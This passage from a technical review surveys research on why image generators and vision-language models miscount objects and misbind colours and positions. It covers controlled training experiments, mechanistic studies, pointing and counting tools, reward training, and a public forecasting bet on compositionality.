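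The reward's penalty for being off by one shrinks as the requested number grows. Drawing five objects instead of four scores 0.78, but drawing 31 instead of 30 scores 0.97, so training only weakly corrects small errors in large counts.

Rewarding a model for drawing small numbers of objects correctly also does not teach it to draw larger numbers. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other researchers had trained with a reward method called Flow-GRPO. It drew the right number of objects 95 per cent of the time when asked for four, 44 per cent for five and 2.5 per cent for seven. Yue and Vance tested two reward-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both drew small numbers of objects more accurately than the original, but they drew no more objects when a prompt asked for 30 than when it asked for 12.

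## What training data teach image generators about several objects

Image generators may make mistakes because a concept is rare in the training data, as when few captions mention nine objects, or because a combination is absent although its parts are common. For example, the data may include many black spheres and many blue cubes but never the two together. More examples should help with a rare concept, but to generate an absent combination, the model must recombine what it has learned.

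In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) looked for rare concepts in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of web images that many generators trained on. Stable Diffusion 3 tended to draw a given number of objects more accurately if captions mentioned that number more often. But larger numbers are rarer in captions and harder to draw, so the correlation does not show that rarity causes the errors. To separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, the researchers built their own training data, called MOSAIC.

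### Scenes with one thing varied at a time

MOSAIC consists of computer-rendered scenes, seen from above, in which no object hides another. The colour-binding scenes contain a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. The counting scenes contain one to ten spheres. The spatial scenes contain a brown sphere and a second sphere in one of ten directions from it.

Jeong and colleagues trained small diffusion models, with about 90 million parameters, on 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 scenes. They used a U-Net like the one in Stable Diffusion 2 and a diffusion transformer like the one in Stable Diffusion 3, and trained both from scratch except for a ready-made component that compresses images. The models received a separate label for each colour, number or direction instead of a text prompt, so a poor text encoder could not cause the errors. In some training sets all ten values were equally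 common, while in others the most common value appeared 7.5 times as often as the rarest. The researchers checked the generated pictures with classifiers that were almost perfect on the original scenes.

### Between memorising and generalising

Accuracy on colour binding and spatial relations stayed above 90 per cent at every dataset size and with both architectures, even when some values were rare. Counting was near perfect with 2,000 scenes, much worse with 10,000 and 50,000, and good again with 100,000, where a standard-size model reached 96 per cent. Counting accuracy fell and recovered in this way whether or not the large numbers were rare.

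The model succeeded with 2,000 scenes by memorising them. Jeong and colleagues classed a generated picture as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away, in pixel values, as the second nearest. In all three tasks, nearly all the pictures generated by models trained on the smallest sets met this test. With 200 scenes for each number, a model can get the count right by reproducing one of them. Ten thousand scenes were too many to memorise but too few for the model to learn to place new sets of spheres. Models also moved from memorisation to generalisation in colour binding and spatial relations, but their accuracy did not drop.

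When trained on 10,000 scenes in which every number of spheres was equally common, the U-Net always drew one sphere correctly but drew ten correctly only 44 per cent of the time. Part of Stable Diffusion 3's difficulty with large numbers would therefore probably remain even if captions mentioned every number equally often.

The 44 per cent figure also comes from the best point in training. Accuracy peaked after about 2,000 of the 20,000 steps and then fell, as the model drew too few spheres. It fell first for the largest numbers. The pictures stayed sharp and the training loss kept falling, but the loss on new scenes rose, a sign that the model was fitting details of its training images. Smaller and larger models showed the same decline in accuracy at intermediate dataset sizes. The vectors for the ten numbers also moved closer together, but accuracy still fell when the researchers trained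 the label encoder to keep them apart.

A model's counting can also improve while its training loss stays flat. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained a model from scratch on 10,000 images of two to seven circles. It drew the right number 14 per cent of the time after 30,000 steps, 95 per cent after 120,000 and 100 per cent after about 200,000, while the loss stayed at about 0.017. Someone who had stopped training after 30,000 steps, when the loss was already flat, might have concluded that the model could not learn to count.

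### Crowded scenes and fixed positions

MOSAIC's counting scenes contain up to ten objects, while its basic colour scenes contain only two. Describing the positions of ten spheres takes 20 coordinates, and a sphere and a cube take four, so a counting model has to learn a far larger range of layouts. To test how much this matters, Jeong and colleagues added objects to the scenes in the other tasks, up to ten in all. They duplicated the coloured spheres and cubes, and scattered extra blue spheres around the spatial scenes. With 10,000 training scenes, accuracy fell in both tasks, though less than in counting. Crowding therefore lowered accuracy more than rare values did, but it does not explain all of the difficulty of counting.

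The researchers then simplified the counting scenes by dividing the picture into ten sectors. One sphere always lay in the first sector, two spheres lay in the first two, and so on, though their positions varied slightly at random within each sector. Counting accuracy rose sharply at every dataset size where it had been poor.

The same remedy worked on more realistic scenes of cars on textured backgrounds, using text prompts and a model of about 200 million parameters. With 10,000 scenes, accuracy was 70.0 per cent for random positions and 99.2 per cent for fixed sectors. With 100,000 scenes, it was 87.2 and 99.8 per cent. At random positions, accuracy with 100,000 scenes recovered less fully for cars than for plain spheres. Counting also got worse when the objects in a scene varied in shape, size and colour.

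Like the grid that Zhao and colleagues used, fixed sectors make the task easier because the model can fill each sector from the number alone. The model's success shows that it can link number labels to places, which is easier than drawing seven objects anywhere.

### Combinations missing from training

To study absent combinations, Jeong and colleagues arranged the colours in a 10 × 10 table, with sphere colours in the rows and cube colours in the columns. Removing the pairs along a diagonal takes one pair from each row and column, so every colour stays in the training data but each sphere colour loses one of its ten cube colours. They removed one, three, five or eight diagonals and kept the total number of scenes about the same. With eight removed, 20 pairs remain, and the model has seen each sphere colour with only two cube colours. For the other tasks, the tables paired numbers with colours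 and directions with colours.

Accuracy on the held-out pairs fell in all three tasks as the researchers removed more diagonals. Training on 100,000 scenes instead of 10,000 raised accuracy but did not stop the decline. Accuracy fell least for colour binding, more for counting, and most for spatial relations. The order was different for single concepts, where directions were easy and numbers were hard.

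The errors also differed between tasks when half of the pairs were missing. In colour binding, the model confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue. In counting, it was usually off by one. Its errors in direction were scattered widely, so it had not learned direction separately from the colours it had seen there.

Several attempted remedies did little. Accuracy levelled off with longer training. Pretraining a label encoder to keep the labels distinct brought only small gains in the U-Net. CLIP text prompts helped the diffusion transformer somewhat more, but accuracy still fell as pairs disappeared from the training data. Fixed sectors made numbers and directions slightly more accurate but colours less accurate, so overall accuracy hardly changed. In a test with pairs of everyday objects, such as a dog and a laptop, the model often drew only one of the two if they had never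 appeared together in its training data.

Sethi and colleagues tested how many combinations of shape and colour a model must see in training before it can draw new ones. They trained each model on about 15,000 images of single coloured shapes. When each shape had appeared in two colours on average, accuracy on new combinations was about 40 per cent. With four colours it ranged from 59 to 100 per cent, and with six or more it was 100 per cent. Adding combinations improved accuracy even when the number of images stayed the same, but adding images of the same combinations did not. Another test paired one to three objects with eight colours. Models trained on roughly a quarter or half of all pairs drew the right number of objects for about 38 per cent of new pairs, and models trained on three quarters did so for 97 per cent.

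MOSAIC's hardest setting, which gives each colour two partners, is therefore in the range where models also fail with a single object. Web captions probably leave similar gaps because they cover only a fraction of possible pairings. CLIP's training batches likewise seldom include a caption with the colours swapped.

### When a model can recombine what it has learned

Early work on this question used scenes with one object. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. The training data included four of the eight combinations. The models learned those first, then the three that differed from the closest training example in one property, and finally the one that differed in two.

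Okawa and colleagues explained the delay with a simple model. If a network has a probability $p$ of acquiring each skill at any training step, the probability that it has all $n$ skills after $t$ steps is

$$P=\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If a generator has a 50 per cent chance of having each of three independent skills, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of having all three. At 90 per cent each, the chance is 73 per cent. Steady improvement in each skill can therefore look like a sudden improvement on tasks that need all three.

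That model explains why recombination comes late, but some networks never learn to recombine. In one experiment, a label value appeared only with small triangles during training. Given that value, the network drew small triangles even when the other labels called for a circle. Fine-tuning on more combinations either failed to fix the error or made the network forget other things it had learned.

Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, gives a condition under which recombination should work. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the score, which is the direction in which to change each pixel to make the noisy picture more likely. Suppose a picture $x$ has to satisfy several requests $c_1,\dots,c_K$, each of which controls its own region $M_j$, and the regions neither overlap nor depend on one another. The probability of the picture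 is then a product:

$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_K)=p(x_{\text{rest}})\prod_{j=1}^{K}p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only one term of that sum contains a given pixel $i$ in region $M_j$. The score at that pixel is therefore

$$s_i=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\log p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j)$$

which depends only on the pixel's own region and its own request. Bradley calls this a local conditional score and proves that scores have this form exactly when the probability splits into such a product. A model that has learned local scores can draw more objects than it saw in training, because each region poses a familiar problem. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) used a related idea to draw several objects at chosen places by adding up the scores of models that had each learned to draw only one.

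Bradley tested the condition on rendered scenes of simple objects, with models that took the objects' locations as input. The table gives the largest number of locations each model could handle. The measure is generous because a model only had to succeed sometimes at every number up to that limit.

| Information the model received | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
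|---|---|---|---|
| Map marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Map marking one object at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Map marking one object, with local scores enforced | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The first three models had the same architecture and training images. Among the versions trained on one to three objects, only the one with the complete map had scores that responded mainly to nearby locations while the picture was still noisy. Building this restriction into a model that had failed raised its limit from two objects to nine. This result is strong evidence that local scores are enough for recombination in this setting.

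The same condition helps to explain MOSAIC's results on counting. "Seven spheres" splits into independent regions when the spheres are in fixed sectors, which makes counting easy, but not when their positions are random. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that training will find the right solution, however. Colour and direction are independent in MOSAIC's spatial scenes, so a model could in principle recombine them freely, yet the models did worst on these scenes. Bradley's model with the list of coordinates had also seen suitable data but failed to learn local scores.

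Bradley asked SDXL for a picture of a horse between a dog and a cat, specifying which side each should be on. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the requested positions, and removing a word from the prompt changed the score by nearly the same amount at different places in the picture.

Words such as "watercolour" affect every pixel, so Bradley also looked for separation in SDXL's internal vectors. Concepts from different categories, such as animals and art styles, had similarities of 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 within a category. The theory requires separate concepts to have a similarity of zero, so SDXL only partly meets the condition.

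### Whether more data fixes counting

MOSAIC's recovery at 100,000 scenes suggests that a generator will learn to count if it sees enough examples. Zhao and colleagues found no such improvement between 1,000 and 500,000 pictures, and concluded that diffusion models are inherently weak with numbers. The two studies' designs differ in several ways.

| | Jeong and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
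| Numbers requested | 1–10 | 1–50 |
| Model | Trained from scratch | Existing generator with a small trained add-on |
| Pictures per number in the largest set | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pictures processed during training, with repeats | About 41 million | About 640,000 |
| Objects in the test | The same spheres as in training | A kind of object absent from training |

The number of pictures for each requested number cannot explain the disagreement, because it was the same in the largest training sets. Testing on an unfamiliar object cannot explain it either, because when Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on elephants, it drew the right number of elephants 24 per cent of the time and the right number of rabbits 22 per cent of the time.

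The range of numbers explains part of the miscounting. For one to ten objects, the fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev was off by only 0.2 to 0.3 objects on average, whatever the size of its training set. For more than 30, it was off by seven or eight. When Zhao and colleagues extended the range to 100 objects, exact accuracy on one to ten fell from 78 to 64 per cent, despite a training set twice as large. A model that can place ten spheres may still need far more training to place 40.

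But fine-tuning also achieved little with small numbers of objects. Zhao and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 17,509 realistic scenes with two to six objects, and its accuracy rose only from 72.5 to 74.8 per cent. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 captioned images from SPEC, a benchmark of more realistic scenes. The training loss fell for both spatial relations and counting, but accuracy improved for spatial relations and got worse for counting. This happened with add-ons of different sizes and at different learning rates. The drop in counting accuracy resembles the decline in MOSAIC's counting models with 10,000 scenes, although here an automatic detector, which makes mistakes, graded the images.

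Training length is another possible explanation. Jeong and colleagues' models processed about 64 times as many pictures as Zhao and colleagues' did. Sethi and colleagues' model still drew the wrong number of objects 86 per cent of the time after processing 3.8 million pictures. However, Zhao and colleagues' generators had already been trained before the study, and their accuracy had levelled off, after about 3,000 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training the same small add-on for longer might therefore not have helped.

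Training on more pictures of the same numbers of objects also does not teach a model to draw new numbers. Sethi and colleagues trained models on images of two to seven circles at random positions, then asked for zero, one, eight or nine. Accuracy on these new numbers stayed between 13 and 18 per cent as the training set grew from 10,000 to 80,000 images. When the circles were on a regular lattice, the models drew every trained number perfectly and averaged 52.5 per cent accuracy on the new ones, but one of the three training runs failed on every new number except zero.

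Both results on scale could therefore be right. Training all of a model's weights for long enough can teach it the numbers in its data when the scenes are simple, but adjusting a small part of an existing generator seems to improve exact counts much less. To find out whether the recovery extends to large numbers, researchers could train a model from scratch on up to 50 objects at random positions for as long as Jeong and colleagues trained theirs, which neither study did.

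## Does knowing the mechanism predict when the errors go away?

Knowing how an error arises could let researchers explain it, predict which inputs will cause it, and predict which change to a model will remove it. Studies of mechanisms have explained many errors and can predict which scenes will be hard, although simple descriptions of a scene often predict this about as well. The best forecast of a successful change from these studies is that VLMs will search and count better if they learn to point to objects one at a time, but so far this has held mainly in artificial scenes. Much of the improvement in image generators came from methods that use no knowledge of the models' internals, and the forecasts that named a date came from extrapolating trends.

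### Explaining an error afterwards

An explanation deserves some trust if changing the supposed cause changes the output, and several have passed that test. The formula that combines three lookup mechanisms matched Gemma 2 2B's answers with a score of 0.95, and amplifying stray red signals in FLUX.1-schnell turned the blue object red in a quarter of the images. Repairs have been less successful. Supplying the right position IDs recovered at most about half of the accuracy that VLMs lost to shared features, and the researchers had to know where the missing object was to do it.

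Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, found an even wider gap between explaining the errors and fixing them. Zhang tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects an image contains. In 68 to 91 per cent of the errors, the middle layers still encoded the right answer. This suggests that the later layers fail to use it, and that intervening in the middle layers might correct the output.

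Zhang tried this by patching, which means replacing a model's activations with those from another run. Patching whole layers never meaningfully changed the answer in any of the three models. Patching single attention heads also failed in two of them, including all 12,600 attempts in Qwen, and worked for only one head in the third, InternVL3.

Zhang could still sort the errors into three kinds: the model had not perceived the object, had encoded the answer without using it, or had let a prior expectation override the image. Interventions affected each kind differently, but they needed Zhang to supply the correct labels, so they are not a usable repair. Other parts of the network may also have compensated for the patches. Even so, finding the right answer in a layer is evidently a poor guide to where a repair would work.

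### Predicting which inputs will fail

Savietto and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict errors from a model's internals, using the overlap between object vectors to forecast accuracy in crowded scenes. This approach is worth the extra work only if it predicts errors better than simpler methods. Campbell and colleagues had already predicted which scenes would cause errors by counting feature triplets, which requires only a list of the objects in the picture.

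Another of Savietto and colleagues' experiments suggests that the predictions relied mostly on shared features. They edited the vectors to turn one object into another, such as a red square into a blue triangle. An edit counted as successful only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still described a third object correctly. Edits succeeded 78 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL and 75 per cent in Gemma 3, but only 36 per cent in InternVL2.5. Yet feature overlap predicted search errors as closely in InternVL as in Qwen, with a correlation of −0.90 in both when the target was present. The accuracy of the predictions therefore did not depend on how well the vectors controlled the model's reports.

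Their colour-matching test is better evidence that internal measurements add information, because the vectors predicted a model's confidence better than the hues did. El-Shangiti and colleagues' detector predicts counting errors on individual images, though it may just be recognising images that are hard for any model.

These forecasts also apply only to the model researchers measured. Overlap in small open models did not predict that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would be almost perfect at this kind of search.

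### Training a model to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues predicted that a model trained to answer directly and one trained to point to each object would learn the training task equally well, but that only the pointing model would cope with scenes outside the training range. They reasoned that a model whose vectors for different objects overlap will confuse those objects if it processes them all at once. It can still learn to answer in one step by exploiting regularities in its training scenes, but these may not hold in other scenes. A model that attends to one object at a time should avoid the confusion while keeping the reusable code that lets it generalise.

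Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained in two versions, one that answered directly and one that pointed. For a search task with 50 coloured letters in each image, the direct version received a short prompt such as "blue H" and learned to answer true or false. The pointing version learned to write the coordinates, shape and colour of one letter after another, stopping when it reached the target. None of the 2,000 training scenes contained more than one target.

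Both versions learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When they were then tested on scenes with up to 50 targets, only the pointing version did well. These scenes should be easier, because a target is harder to miss. The direct version failed the way a model would if it had learned to notice one odd letter rather than the combination of blue and H.

For counting, both versions trained on scenes of up to 10 objects and were tested on 11 to 15. The variety of objects also changed between training and testing. The pointing version generalised well in every condition, while the direct version did badly in all of them and fell to 0 per cent at the larger counts. Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends, so both predictions held.

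Learning to point also shifted much of Qwen2.5-VL's attention from the distractors to the target.

### Search heads

To see how pointing works, Haputhanthri and colleagues returned to Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point. A few heads in layer 19, which the researchers call search heads, produce the attention that guides the model's coordinates. The researchers learned how the model uses these heads by copying attention maps between objects while the model was writing a list.

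Molmo goes through the objects in a fixed order. When the researchers gave it the map of a later object too early, it wrote that object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they gave it the map of an object it had already listed, it went on to the objects it had not yet reached instead of starting again from that one. The model therefore keeps some record of how far it has got.

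Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Preventing even a few of the most important ones from attending to the image greatly reduced accuracy on 100 test examples, while doing the same to random heads made little difference.

Among the written answer formats tested, putting each object's coordinates immediately before its description worked best. Putting the description first or replacing the coordinates with dots worked less well. This fits the proposed mechanism, because writing the coordinates first lets attention settle on one place before the model names the features there. Giving the direct version a longer prompt did not fix its errors.

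### What the pointing result establishes

The counting result is less specific to binding than it may seem. The training answers number the objects 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the pointing version could get the total by copying the last number. Written lists help language models count items in text in much the same way. The direct version had to give totals it had never given in training, and Pang and colleagues' small VLM likewise failed as soon as the number of stones exceeded its training range. Counting every object in a picture also does not require matching colours to shapes. However, the version with dots kept the numbers and descriptions and still did worse, so the coordinates also helped.

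The prediction also owed much to Treisman and Gelade's theory of human attention, and Molmo's developers had shown that pointing helps before anyone had described search heads. Haputhanthri and colleagues say they wanted to explain why such procedures work, not to propose a new one. Their measurements added a reason to expect the direct version to fail outside its training range.

Real photographs were harder. After training on 21,699 photographs with up to 10 objects, the pointing version again generalised better to 11 to 15 objects, but both versions struggled even with the numbers they had trained on. The method also needs a program that writes a correct list of coordinates for every training scene, which works for narrow tasks but is unlikely to work for visual reasoning in general. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning might remove that need.

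*Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026) supports the practical claim with a separate test of several ways to get VLMs to count. Writing the objects' coordinates before the total gave the highest accuracy, and over 94 per cent of the points were correct by a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects. This method also improved generalisation on artificial and real images.

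### Lines and tags

If VLMs fail because they process objects all at once, input that encourages them to go step by step might improve their performance without retraining. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* tested a simple version of this idea by drawing three horizontal lines across each image, numbering the four bands, and telling the model to scan them in order.

On a search task with 20 to 50 flat shapes, they combined accuracy with the target present, $P$, and accuracy with it absent, $A$, into one score:

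$$\text{score}=\frac{2PA}{P+A}$$

A model that always answers "absent" scores zero. The lines raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.48 to 0.73 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.34 to 0.66. Instructions without the lines were not enough and sometimes made the results worse.

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, let nine VLMs use tools modelled on the way children count. A model could choose a point in the image, and a program drew a numbered tag there and returned the marked image. In other conditions, the model could also enlarge part of the image, grey out objects it had counted or add a grid. None of the tools could detect objects, so the model still had to find them.

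The table gives the percentage of exact counts with and without each aid. The number of flat shapes ranged from 10 to 20, and the number of dots went up to 60.

| Aid | Model | Images | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines | GPT-4o | Flat shapes | 12.0 | 38.8 |
| Three lines | GPT-4o | Photographs | 29.8 | 35.7 |
| Three lines | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flat shapes | 5.8 | 40.8 |
| Three lines | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Photographs | 18.9 | 17.3 |
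| Numbered tags | GPT-5 mini | Dots | 48.0 | 18.0 |
| Numbered tags | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dots | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Numbered tags | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Dots | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| Numbered tags | Qwen3-VL-32B | Photographs, 2–10 objects | 65.6 | 78.9 |

The lines helped much less with photographs than with drawings, and Qwen's large gain on flat shapes may not come from better counting. With the lines, it was right 45, 59 and 77 per cent of the time for 12, 16 and 20 objects, but only 13 and 10 per cent for 14 and 18. Since 12, 16 and 20 are multiples of four, Qwen may have estimated the number in one band and multiplied by four. Its 41 per cent accuracy for 10 objects does not fit that explanation, so this is only a guess.

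Tags clearly improved counting in photographs of small numbers of objects for only one of the nine models, Qwen3-VL-32B. They made four models clearly worse at counting dots and one clearly better. Asking Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to reason step by step in text helped slightly more than tags, raising its score on dots to 58 per cent.

The main difference between the models was how accurately they could point. GPT-5 mini's tags typically missed the object by 4 per cent of the image's shorter side, compared with 0.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 mini left about 79 of every 100 objects untagged, and about a third of the time its answer didn't match the number of tags it had placed. In the pointing experiment, the researchers had trained the model to point accurately, which helps explain why the results differed.

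In another test, the models that pointed well used the tags they saw. When the program secretly removed a correct tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 mini did so in 33 per cent.

Working more strictly in sequence did not make the models more accurate. Listing coordinates without seeing any marks matched or beat tagging in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 51.5 per cent when forced to place one tag at a time and 54.4 per cent when it could place several at once. Counting order should not affect an exact count, but Flash-Lite gave the same answer on only 44 per cent of the dot images when the order was reversed, compared with 65 per cent when it repeated the same order. Serial processing can help, but a model also has to locate each object accurately and keep track of which ones it has counted.

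### Reward training

Reward training has greatly improved image generators without any analysis of their activations. In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 1.4 million comparisons showing which of two pictures people preferred, then used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward did not refer specifically to numbers or colours, but the generator's GenEval score rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for counting and from 0.52 to 0.70 for drawing two objects, each in a specified colour. This may be because people prefer pictures that match the prompt.

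Generators trained directly on GenEval's rules score even higher. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a rise from 0.63 to 0.95 for Flow-GRPO, the best-known of these methods, and a best score of 0.97. *DeFlowCritic* (2026) describes GenEval as close to saturated for a generator trained on its prompts, and reports its main results on GenEval 2 and T2I-CompBench++ instead.

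Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, investigated what Flow-GRPO had taught Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They drew 32 pictures for each of GenEval's 553 prompts before and after the training, and calculated how often at least one of $k$ pictures would be right. If $m$ of $n$ pictures are right, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

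The fraction is the chance that all $k$ pictures are wrong. The table gives percentages under a rule that is stricter than GenEval's because it requires the exact number of every object.

| Skill | One picture, before | One picture, after | Best of 32, before | Best of 32, after | Pictures needed before training to match one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 55 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 8 |
| Two objects, a colour each | 37 | 79 | 90 | 98 | 8 |
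| Position of two objects | 16 | 94 | 69 | 100 | More than 128 |

The original generator could already draw the right number of objects for nearly every prompt if it had enough attempts. Training mostly made it do so more often, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. Drawing eight pictures with the original model and using GenEval's detector to choose one would work about as well as training. If every prompt had the same 55 per cent chance of success, four pictures would have been enough, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain prompts.

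Positions improved differently. The original generator had failed 32 times on each of 31 position prompts. After training, it solved all of them, with an average success rate of 93 per cent. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking. Colour binding showed some of both patterns. The trained generator could solve nine of the ten two-colour prompts that the original never got right, but its average success rate on the ten was only 24 per cent.

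Zhang and Liu attribute the difference to how the training works. Flow-GRPO generates 24 pictures for a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If a prompt succeeds 1 per cent of the time, 79 per cent of such groups contain no success to learn from. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so successes on some prompts can help with others if the failures have a common cause, such as the model ignoring words for position.

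This account led to several predictions, including that a short training run would improve existing skills without producing new ones. Zhang and Liu tested this by training on about 14,000 pictures that left out 20 kinds of object. Counting accuracy on those objects rose from 55 to 65 per cent, but the generator still solved almost none of the prompts that the original model had never solved. In a longer run on positions alone, it began to solve such prompts, first for objects in the training pictures and later for others.

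They also expected the training to reduce variety, and the average difference between pictures made from the same prompt fell by a third. They predicted that the generator would keep unusual readings of words as long as training penalised it for departing from the original model. With the penalty, it drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector rejected. A version trained without the penalty drew an animal every time, but gave every picture the same pale background.

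Most of these predictions about a change to a model held, but they come from reasoning about the training procedure, not from knowledge of how the generator represents objects. Zhang and Liu also did not measure whether successes on different prompts push the weights in the same direction. Their result for counting fits studies of the starting noise, in which some noise samples already lead to the right small number. However, after training on GenEval's small numbers, the Flow-GRPO version that Zhao and colleagues tested still almost always failed on seven objects.

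### Planning first and checking afterwards

Some generators write a plan in text before they draw. *FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods built on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can both describe and draw pictures. One of them, T2I-R1, first expands the prompt through written reasoning. On GenEval, it scored 0.52 for counting, lower than the original model's 0.59, and its score for two colours barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.65. On GenEval++, a harder test, planning raised the colour score from 0.45 to 0.68 but the counting score only from 0.30 to 0.33.

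In Kim and colleagues' own method, the model checks the picture after drawing it. It splits the prompt into separate requirements, such as "three plates" and "a pink oven", checks whether the picture meets each one, and edits the picture where it doesn't. The counting score was 0.59 for the first picture, 0.70 after one round of correction and 0.72 after two. With longer training, it reached 0.81. The score for two colours stayed at 0.77 through both rounds of correction, so its gain over the original model came from training.

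The mechanism explains this pattern well in hindsight. A plan can specify three plates, but the drawing step still does not count them. Checking adds the missing comparison between the picture and the prompt. Planning can still help when the hard part is working out what to draw, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote GenOlympiad's prompts for GPT-Image-2.5.

### A forecast from trends

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter 100 dollars that by June 2025 AI would master image compositionality, the ability to combine objects and properties as a prompt specifies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he recalls that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could not draw a red sphere on a blue cube beside a yellow pyramid, and that he guessed "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these problems within a few months. The data company Surge AI describes his argument as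 the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models with more data will fix most such errors without a fundamentally new design.

His opponent, Vitor, disagreed, writing that "truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", meaning it would take something close to general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reproduces the comment.

According to Surge AI, the bet used five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of ten pictures was completely right. These prompts test binding, such as putting the lipstick on the fox and not the astronaut, but they don't test counting, because none specifies more than one of anything.

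The bet's terms were also lenient. A generator that draws each scene correctly 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of getting a given scene right at least once in ten tries, and about a 99 per cent chance of winning the bet.

Alexander first declared victory in September 2022, based on results from Google's Imagen, but that was premature. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance of a win during 2023, but it didn't happen. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* later judged that Imagen 3 passed four of the five prompts with only four pictures per prompt. Alexander declared the final win on July 8, 2025, based on pictures from ChatGPT 4o.

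Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms, but denied in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that the result showed AI had mastered compositionality. Generators that can put lipstick on a fox still miscount when asked for many objects.

The forecast was right about the direction and the three-year deadline, but Alexander's guess of a few months and the Metaculus forecast were both too early. One correct forecast is weak evidence for a general method of forecasting, though Alexander did give a date and a test that could prove him wrong. His guess about better language models was also a rough prediction about a mechanism, and controlled comparisons later showed that stronger text encoders make pictures match their prompts better.

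### Predictions and their results

Outside researchers cannot examine the internals of the strongest commercial models. Jia and colleagues could measure where Gemini and GPT models placed their tags, but could not look for search heads in them. All nine models saw the same 50 images of up to 60 dots, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the right number for all 50 without tools. Its answers used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens across the tests. It may have gone through the dots one by one in those tokens, but outsiders cannot check. Outside researchers therefore test their explanations mostly on smaller open models, while the errors often become rare first in models they cannot examine.

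| Prediction | Basis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches fail more often when the objects' vectors overlap | Vectors inside the model | Savietto and colleagues: three open VLMs | Held, but shared features alone predict much of the pattern |
| A VLM that points will generalise and one that answers directly will not | Overlapping vectors and human attention | Haputhanthri and colleagues: training on up to 10 objects, testing on 11 to 15 | Held in artificial scenes, where the direct version fell to 0 per cent; both were weak on photographs |
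| Dividing an image into bands will reduce errors | Human attention | *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*: four VLMs | Large gains for some models on drawings, small or none on photographs |
| Tools that help children count will help VLMs | Child development | Jia and colleagues: nine VLMs | Mostly failed; tags lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on dots from 48 to 18 per cent |
| Short reward training will make correct pictures more frequent without solving new prompts | The training procedure | Zhang and Liu: about 14,000 training pictures | Held |
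| Image generators will pass three of five complex prompts by June 2025 | Trends | Alexander's bet | Held |
| A generator will win that bet in 2023 | Trends | Metaculus: forecast of 90 per cent | Failed |
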